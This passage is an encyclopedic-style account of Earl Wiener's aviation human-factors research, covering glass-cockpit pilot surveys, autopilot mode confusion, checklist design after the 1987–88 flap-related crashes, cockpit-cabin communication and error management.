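In 1993 Continental asked Wiener for advice on training pilots for its first glass-cockpit aircraft. The resulting study focused on the 757 and surveyed pilots three times: on the first day of training, three or four months later, and about a year after that.

Of the 150 pilots who volunteered, 147 gave usable answers on the first day, 102 replied to the second questionnaire, and 99 completed all three. The researchers also interviewed 20 airline pilots. They rode in the jump seat only to familiarise themselves with the operation.

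The pilots had high morale and generally favourable views of the training and the automation. Only about 10% said they were very apprehensive about the course. Nearly three-quarters chose the 757 as the Continental aircraft they would most like to fly if pay and trips were equal. But they answered before they had flown it for the airline, and they had already applied to fly it.

Training had improved a great deal by the time of the Continental study. In the early and mid-1980s, about 15 to 17% of pilots moving to a glass cockpit typically failed the course, compared with less than 1% for conventional aircraft. The glass-cockpit failure rate had since fallen to about 1%, and only two pilots in the study's sample failed.

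Wiener and colleagues attributed the good mood partly to the technology, but also to the airline's recovery and to two popular fleet managers, whom senior management had allowed to choose their own instructors. The later answers may look somewhat too favourable because a third of the original group had gone. Continental had cancelled its order for 767s and let disappointed pilots leave the 757 fleet, and some of the least satisfied may have been among those who left.

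The researchers had hoped to use training grades as a more objective measure. Nearly every grade was "satisfactory", so they learned nothing from them.

Worries about manual skill and time spent looking outside remained. Wiener and colleagues knew of only one experiment on skill loss, by Veillette in 1995, which had found significantly weaker manual flying among crews of automated aircraft. Long-haul pilots have the added problem that they seldom take off or land. In an article on a later test of manual flying, the Flight Safety Foundation noted that a 20-hour assignment might include 12 or 15 take-offs and landings for a pilot of smaller airliners, but typically only two for a pilot of large ones.

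Delta and then Continental responded with written policies on automation. Pilots had to be proficient at every level of automation, but the crew could normally choose which level to use, including none. Federal rules still required certain automatic features for landing in poor visibility. Wiener and colleagues thought airlines should also teach and test pilots' judgement about when to use each level.

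### Safer aircraft and new errors

Accident records may make Wiener's concerns seem overstated. Boeing published figures in 1997 showing that glass-cockpit airliners went considerably longer than older ones between accidents that destroyed the aircraft, and Airbus reported similar results. Boeing's calculation predated three 757 crashes in 1995 and 1996, but the newer aircraft still had the better record after analysts included those crashes.

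Wiener and colleagues accepted the figures but questioned what had caused the difference. Older aircraft had done more of their flying when warning devices, weather information and air traffic control were poorer. Newer aircraft also had better engines and wings, and their crews had better procedures. Comparing whole aircraft can't separate the effect of the cockpit from the effects of these other differences.

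Given these figures, it is hard to argue that automation has made flying more dangerous overall. But one kind of accident can become more common even as the total falls. Automatic navigation, for example, removes many arithmetic mistakes but makes it possible for a crew to select the wrong point and have the aircraft fly there accurately. Since nearly all new airliners would soon have flight management systems, Wiener and colleagues thought it more useful to ask how to make people and machines work together more reliably.

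### Confusion over modes

An autopilot has many modes, such as holding a speed or descending at a fixed rate. A pilot makes a mode error by choosing the wrong mode, misunderstanding what it will do, or failing to notice that the system has changed modes by itself. Wiener and Curry pointed out the problem in 1980, and it played a part in several glass-cockpit accidents from 1988 on.

In 1998, Hutchins and colleagues sent a survey to 2,909 pilots of the 757 and 767 at a large US airline and received 562 usable replies. Fifteen of the survey's sixteen statements came from Wiener's 1989 questionnaire, some with slight changes. In the results below, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement.

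| Statement, in brief | Average in 1998 | Compared with Wiener's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| I use automation because it helps get the job done | 3.84 | More agreement |
| I always know which mode the autopilot is in | 3.72 | Almost identical |
| I worry about losing my flying skills | 3.43 | Similar, with more strong agreement |
| The automation still does things that surprise me | 3.37 | Slightly less agreement |
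| Setting up the automation takes longer than flying by hand or with a plain autopilot | 3.17 | More agreement |
| Automation does not reduce total workload | 2.69 | Less evenly divided, leaning towards disagreement |
| There are modes and features I don't understand | 2.48 | More strong disagreement |

The two groups gave similar answers even though they worked for different airlines and the later one had far more experience of automation. On average, pilots in 1998 agreed both that they always knew which mode the automation was in and that it still surprised them. However, pilots who were more confident about modes tended to report fewer surprises.

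Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were also more comfortable with them. Hutchins and colleagues believed that much of pilots' understanding came from airline flying after formal training. That is plausible, but a single survey can't rule out that uncomfortable pilots had moved to other aircraft. Only about a fifth of the pilots replied, and some may have overstated how well they followed the modes.

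The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods went beyond opinion by observing pilots and testing their understanding in experiments, and they documented gaps in what pilots knew about the modes. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, which draws on their studies and on Wiener's 1989 report, argues that such problems are symptoms of a deeper problem rather than separate glitches. If so, fixing confusing modes one at a time won't be enough.

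Mode confusion is still common. Joris Field surveyed 145 airline pilots and found that they experienced it twice a year on average, according to Avi-Go's short news item *Automation Surprise*. The largest source was vertical navigation, the function that manages climbs and descents.

### Official reviews

The accidents of the late 1980s and 1990s led regulators to examine the same problems. The Federal Aviation Administration published a major review of cockpit design and crew performance in 1996. According to the journalist David Learmount, the review attributed the problems to design, training, procedures and regulations that took too little account of human performance. It also cited poor communication between crew members and a basic lack of knowledge. NASA and the agency then set up a team to carry out its recommendations.

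One gap was in certification, the agency's process for approving new aircraft designs. The rules predated flight management systems, and certification specialists knew far more about engines and structures than about how a pilot might misread a mode. Wiener and colleagues expected the review to be the basis for future standards.

Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation surveyed 1,268 pilots in the Asia-Pacific region, many times the number in Wiener's Continental study, and found that most liked to fly part of each trip by hand. Its *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998) made recommendations on modes, flying skills, training and air traffic control, and the bureau thanked Wiener for his contribution. The Flight Safety Foundation reprinted the survey in 1999 alongside Wiener's Continental report.

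In its 2003 design standard and its later reminders to airlines about manual flying, the Federal Aviation Administration returned to the same concerns.

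## What did Wiener contribute on checklists, crew communication and human error?

On 16 August 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. Flaps and slats extend from the wing to give extra lift at low speed. The aircraft barely climbed before it hit a light pole and crashed onto a road. The crew's checklist called for setting the flaps and slats, and a warning system that should have caught the omission also failed. That November, Wiener testified at a public hearing of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist.

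The Board recommended research into whether some ways of presenting a checklist worked better than others. Wiener took up the question with Asaf Degani, then his student at Miami, whose master's thesis became their NASA report, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990). They began with the printed card and its layout but came to see these as "only the outer shell of the problem". The larger question was why trained pilots misused or skipped checklists.

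They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one US airline, about 140 hours of flying, without telling the crews what they were looking for. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports.

### How a normal checklist works

A normal checklist covers routine stages of a flight, such as starting the engines, taxiing and landing. Most airlines relied mainly on a method called challenge and response. The pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One pilot then reads each item from the card, both look at the control or instrument, and the other pilot says how it is set. This protects the crew because the checklist goes over work they have already done and each pilot checks the other.

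Degani and Wiener saw crews give up one or both protections. Some recited the checklist from memory at night with no light on the card, or touched the card without taking it out of its slot. Some pilots read out the items without looking up, and some answered without looking at the control. Others called several items at once and got the answers together. Two of the six Boeing 757 crews Degani rode with skipped the airborne checklists for a whole flight. Both times, the first officer was flying and said nothing when the captain ignored the checklist.

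The card also made mistakes easy because it had no marker to show how far the crew had got, so after an interruption they had to remember. Degani and Wiener cited estimates from a handbook on nuclear power plants, which put the chance of missing an item at 1 in 100 without a way to tick items off and 3 in 1,000 with one. Some older airliners had 76 items to check before engine start. If those estimates held in a cockpit and each omission were independent, a crew that couldn't tick items off would miss at least one of the 76 about half the time, compared with about one time in five for a crew that could.

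That is an argument for short lists, but airlines disagreed about how short they should be. Between engine start and take-off, one airline's 757 crews checked 50 items and another's checked 13. Degani and Wiener suspected that a short list also tempted pilots to rely on memory.

### A check spoken but not made

In 1988 Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed just after take-off from Dallas–Fort Worth, also with its flaps and slats retracted. This time the cockpit voice recorder captured the check. The flight engineer called "flaps", and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light". The answer referred to the flap handle, the flap indicator and the light that confirms the slats are out. Investigators found that the answer came less than a second after the call, which left little time to look at all three.

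A pilot who has found the flap handle in the right place on hundreds of flights expects to find it there again. He may answer the checklist item out of habit, or look at the handle and see what he expects. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed admitted that they had at some point looked at a wrongly set item and seen it as correct.

The position of the flaps item on the taxi checklist made things worse. It came after the engine start, and Delta's crew had delayed starting one engine. They began the start believing they were fourth in line for take-off. Within 15 seconds a controller told them to move onto the runway, so they reached a critical item in a hurry. Taxiing would not have alerted them, because an airliner taxis just as well with its flaps up.

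Degani and Wiener offered sixteen guidelines. Several apply directly to this case:

- Put the most critical items near the start of a list, before interruptions become likely.
- Finish the taxi checklist close to the gate and well away from the runway.
- Touch each control while checking it.
- Answer with the actual setting, not just "set" or "checked".
- Check items such as flaps again before take-off if new information could change the setting.

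They also wanted checklists to follow the layout of the cockpit and to include, as the last item, a call that the list was complete. Where the guidelines conflicted, putting critical items early should usually take priority.

The first officer at Dallas had answered with specific settings, so the guideline calling for this would not have saved the flight by itself. Touching the flap handle would have been a stronger check, and checking the flaps earlier in the list would have removed the rush. Degani and Wiener's study is good evidence of how checks fail, but they did not compare crews using their guidelines with crews using ordinary checklists, so it is much weaker evidence of how much a new design would help.

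### From philosophy to practice

If good pilots keep departing from a procedure, the procedure may be at fault. An earlier analysis of 93 accidents that destroyed airliners found that the most common crew-related factor, present in 33% of them, was departure from basic procedures. Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, considered that label somewhat misleading. They wanted investigators to ask first whether the procedure suited the conditions in which crews had to use it.

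They described four levels, which they called the four P's. A company's philosophy is its general view of how to run its flights. Its policies turn that view into broad rules, and its procedures specify what crews should do, when and in what order. Practices are what crews actually do. For example, an airline may see automation as just another tool. Its policy would then let the crew choose which automation to use, and its procedure for an approach would begin with the crew making that choice.

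At one airline, the marketing department wanted captains to stand at the cockpit door and say goodbye to passengers, especially those in first class. First officers therefore had to do most of the shutdown checklist alone, and one pilot no longer checked the other's work.

Pilots also deviated from procedures because they liked to do things their own way, grew complacent, found a rule frustrating or wanted to be funny. One pilot asked a controller for "federal aid to Saint Louis", meaning a clearance. The controller took it as a hijacking signal, and police came to the aircraft.

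Degani and Wiener wanted airlines to set up a formal, non-punitive way for pilots to report bad procedures, with a written reply from management. They did not want a procedure for everything. When a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics in 1989, before crash-landing at Sioux City, the captain asked for the procedure. The flight engineer replied that there was none, so the crew had to improvise.

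Their main proposal was that airlines should write down their philosophy and policies. They hypothesized that this would make procedures more consistent and pilots more willing to follow them. It is plausible that pilots follow rules more readily when they know the reasons, but a written philosophy can still be vague enough to justify almost any procedure.

### The cockpit and the cabin

Wiener also studied communication between cockpit and cabin crews with Rebecca Chute, a researcher at San Jose State University and Ames. In *Cockpit/Cabin Communication* (1995), they reported a survey of pilots and flight attendants at Alaska Airlines and America West. They left 800 questionnaires in randomly chosen company mailboxes, and 177 pilots and 125 flight attendants replied.

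Pilots and flight attendants usually belonged to different departments, trained separately and often met only minutes before a flight. One airline had taught its flight attendants for nine years to expect four specific pieces of information from the cockpit in an emergency, but none of the pilots at a training class had heard of this.

About 63% of the pilots and 68% of the flight attendants thought a single department would be better. Most people in both groups noticed a difference when they worked together for more than one or two flights. Of the flight attendants, 87% said they at least sometimes encountered turbulence without a warning from the cockpit.

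Each group said it introduced itself to the other far more often than the other group reported. Both could be partly right, since a captain might introduce himself to the senior flight attendant but not to the rest of the cabin crew. Only 38% of the questionnaires came back, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

In the sequel in *Cockpit/Cabin Communication*, Chute and Wiener (1996) asked why a flight attendant might keep quiet about a danger. On 10 March 1989 an Air Ontario jet crashed on take-off at Dryden, Canada, with ice on its wings, killing 24 people. A flight attendant, Sonia Hartwick, had seen wet snow building up but did not call the cockpit. Pilots had seemed uninterested when she raised safety concerns before, and she felt management did not support flight attendants who raised them. She also trusted the pilots to know about the snow. An off-duty airline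 pilot on board was worried too, but did not want to intrude on another pilot's authority.

The "sterile cockpit" rule gave US flight attendants a further reason to hesitate. Since 1981 it had banned non-essential activity and conversation in the cockpit during taxi, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet. Flight attendants had to judge what was essential, usually without technical training, and whether the aircraft was below 10,000 feet, with no altimeter in the cabin. After severe turbulence near Orlando, injured flight attendants thought the rule applied and did not tell the pilots about their injuries until the aircraft had parked.

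Automation made the separation between cockpit and cabin crews worse. Flight engineers had sat near the cockpit door and often dealt with cabin problems themselves, but the newer aircraft had no flight engineer.

The rule did address a real danger. Before the Dallas crash, the pilots had chatted with a flight attendant in the cockpit for 17 minutes of their taxi. Relaxing the rule could bring more distractions of that kind, so it makes more sense to teach both crews what counts as urgent. Chute and Wiener recommended joint training, briefings before passengers board, cockpit rides for flight attendants, and having crews introduce themselves.

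Training only the cabin crew would not be enough. On an American Airlines flight into Nashville in 1988, a flight attendant and an off-duty first officer reported smoke, but the captain doubted them even after hearing that the cabin floor was getting soft. AeroSafety World (2012) described a later survey in which some flight attendants still complained of disrespect.

### Managing human error

In his 1993 report on human error, NASA Contractor Report 4547, Wiener set out a general approach to managing errors rather than just preventing them, because an error that someone catches in time need not cause an accident. He used the term "intervention" for any measure that prevents, detects or contains an error.

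Wiener pictured the defences against an error as a series of imperfect filters, an idea he had presented at the Detroit hearing. If a pilot forgets to set the flaps, another crew member may notice, or an odd sound or vibration may reveal the mistake. A warning may sound, or somebody outside the cockpit may see the problem. On some aircraft, an automatic system can act without the crew. An intervention strengthens one of these defences or adds another.

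Wiener divided interventions into two types. A direct intervention targets a specific error. For instance, crews sometimes tried to take off with their controls still locked against the wind. On the Convair airliners of the late 1940s, a small block on the lock's lever kept the throttles from opening far enough for take-off until the crew released the lock. A conditional intervention targets a broader condition, such as poor teamwork, that can lead to many errors. Crew resource management is his main example.

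In 1987 the captain of a Delta Boeing 767 climbing out of Los Angeles meant to operate an engine-control switch but instead cut off the fuel to both engines. The aircraft sank to about 500 feet above the Pacific before the engines restarted. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to move the engine-control switches. After this and other incidents that year, Delta also started crew resource management training for its 7,000 pilots. It is much harder to tell which errors a training course has prevented than whether moving a switch has stopped pilots from confusing it with another.

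Wiener's fifteen guidelines are mostly questions to ask before adopting an intervention. They include whether it addresses a well-defined problem, whether crews will follow it, whether a cheaper or less intrusive method would do the same thing, and whether it avoids punishing crews or adding useless paperwork. The most important question is whether there is evidence that it works. Wiener found little evidence for the sterile cockpit rule, although he thought it useful.

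He still thought good equipment design came first. In his 1988 testimony to Congress, he stated this as an "Iron Law" that a manufacturer pays for good design once, but an airline pays for bad design every day in training and operations. Wiener (1987) had argued in *Management of Human Error by Design* that regulators should consider human error when certifying an aircraft, instead of only measuring workload.

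Several of his examples are remedies that caused new problems. Congress required aircraft to carry emergency radio beacons before the industry thought the beacons were ready, and some early models leaked battery acid that damaged the aircraft. A collision-avoidance system helps pilots avoid other traffic but gives them another reason to look down. One commuter captain flew through his assigned altitude soon after moving from an aircraft with an altitude alerter to one without it. His first officer thought the captain had come to depend on the alerter.

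Degani and Wiener had reported a similar problem with the 757. At one airline, the "no smoking" sign came on automatically when the landing gear went down. This was the flight attendants' signal to prepare for landing. After two landings with flight attendants still standing in the aisle, a government inspector made pilots switch the sign on by hand and added this step to the landing checklist. The change gave pilots another task at a busy time.

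Wiener put the same view more bluntly in "Wiener's Laws", a partly joking list that Aviation Week printed in 2013 from a copy Degani supplied. The laws are numbered 17 to 31, with the first sixteen "intentionally left blank". Law 17 is "Every device creates its own opportunity for human error." In Law 25, Wiener advises anyone facing a problem without a solution to "convene a committee to revise some checklist". In Law 29, he writes that "Whenever you solve a problem you usually create one", and that one can only hope the new problem is less critical.

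Taken literally, Law 29 could discourage any safety measure. The ground proximity warning system is a more encouraging example, because it proved valuable despite its false alarms. Wiener advised looking for new problems a remedy might create before introducing it, and continuing to check afterwards.

### Two edited books

Wiener also brought together other researchers' work in two books. He edited the 684-page *Human Factors in Aviation* (1988) with David Nagel and wrote its chapter on cockpit automation. Other chapters cover subjects including the senses in flight, workload, fatigue, training, displays, helicopters and air traffic control. The reviewer for *Contemporary Psychology* called the book a necessity for human factors psychologists, and the pilots' magazine *Air Line Pilot* also praised it.

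Wiener, Barbara Kanki and Robert Helmreich edited *Cockpit Resource Management* (1993), a book about how crews work together. It includes a chapter on military training and one on what accident investigators had learned about crew training. Wiener's chapter, "Crew Coordination and Training in the High Technology Cockpit", linked crew coordination to his studies of automation.

Other editors have published new editions of both books. Eduardo Salas and Dan Maurino edited the second edition of *Human Factors in Aviation* in 2010, and Joseph Keebler and colleagues edited a third in 2023, with "and Aerospace" added to the title. The other book became *Crew Resource Management* in its second edition, which Kanki, Helmreich and José Anca edited in 2010. Kanki and Anca edited the third in 2019 with Thomas Chidester, who had worked with Wiener on the 1991 simulator study.

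### Use outside automation research

The checklist research reached the industry quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation (1991) described it in a bulletin the year after NASA's report, and Degani and Wiener published a journal version, *Cockpit Checklists*, in 1993. The foundation also published the cabin research for airline crews in *Cockpit and Cabin Crews*, an article by Chute and Wiener (1994).

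The clearest official use of the research is by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry, which lists the 1990 report by Degani and Wiener among the outputs of one of its numbered safety measures. Aviation Week's *Handy References to Guide Your Checklist Design* recommends both the 1990 and 1994 reports to people who write checklists. AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023) traces NASA's checklist research to the Board's recommendations and notes that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority later did its own work. These documents show that the industry distributed and recommended the research, but not how many airlines changed their checklists because of it.

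The main evidence that Wiener influenced airline training is Alan Price's remark about his influence on Delta's course for captains. Price was in a position to know, but he was speaking in a tribute and did not say which ideas the course used. Delta's award to Wiener shows that the airline respected him, but it is not evidence of any particular change in training.

Evidence from other fields is thinner. Degani and Wiener noted in a 1992 NASA brief, *Human Factors Of Flight-Deck Checklists*, that shipping, nuclear power and chemical plants had similar problems with checklists. A company that teaches diving safety hosts a copy of the 1993 journal article, which suggests that the company found the research useful. In 1994 Degani and Wiener suggested that their ideas about procedures might also suit high-technology medicine. Hospitals later adopted checklists widely, but that alone does not show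 that they drew on this research.
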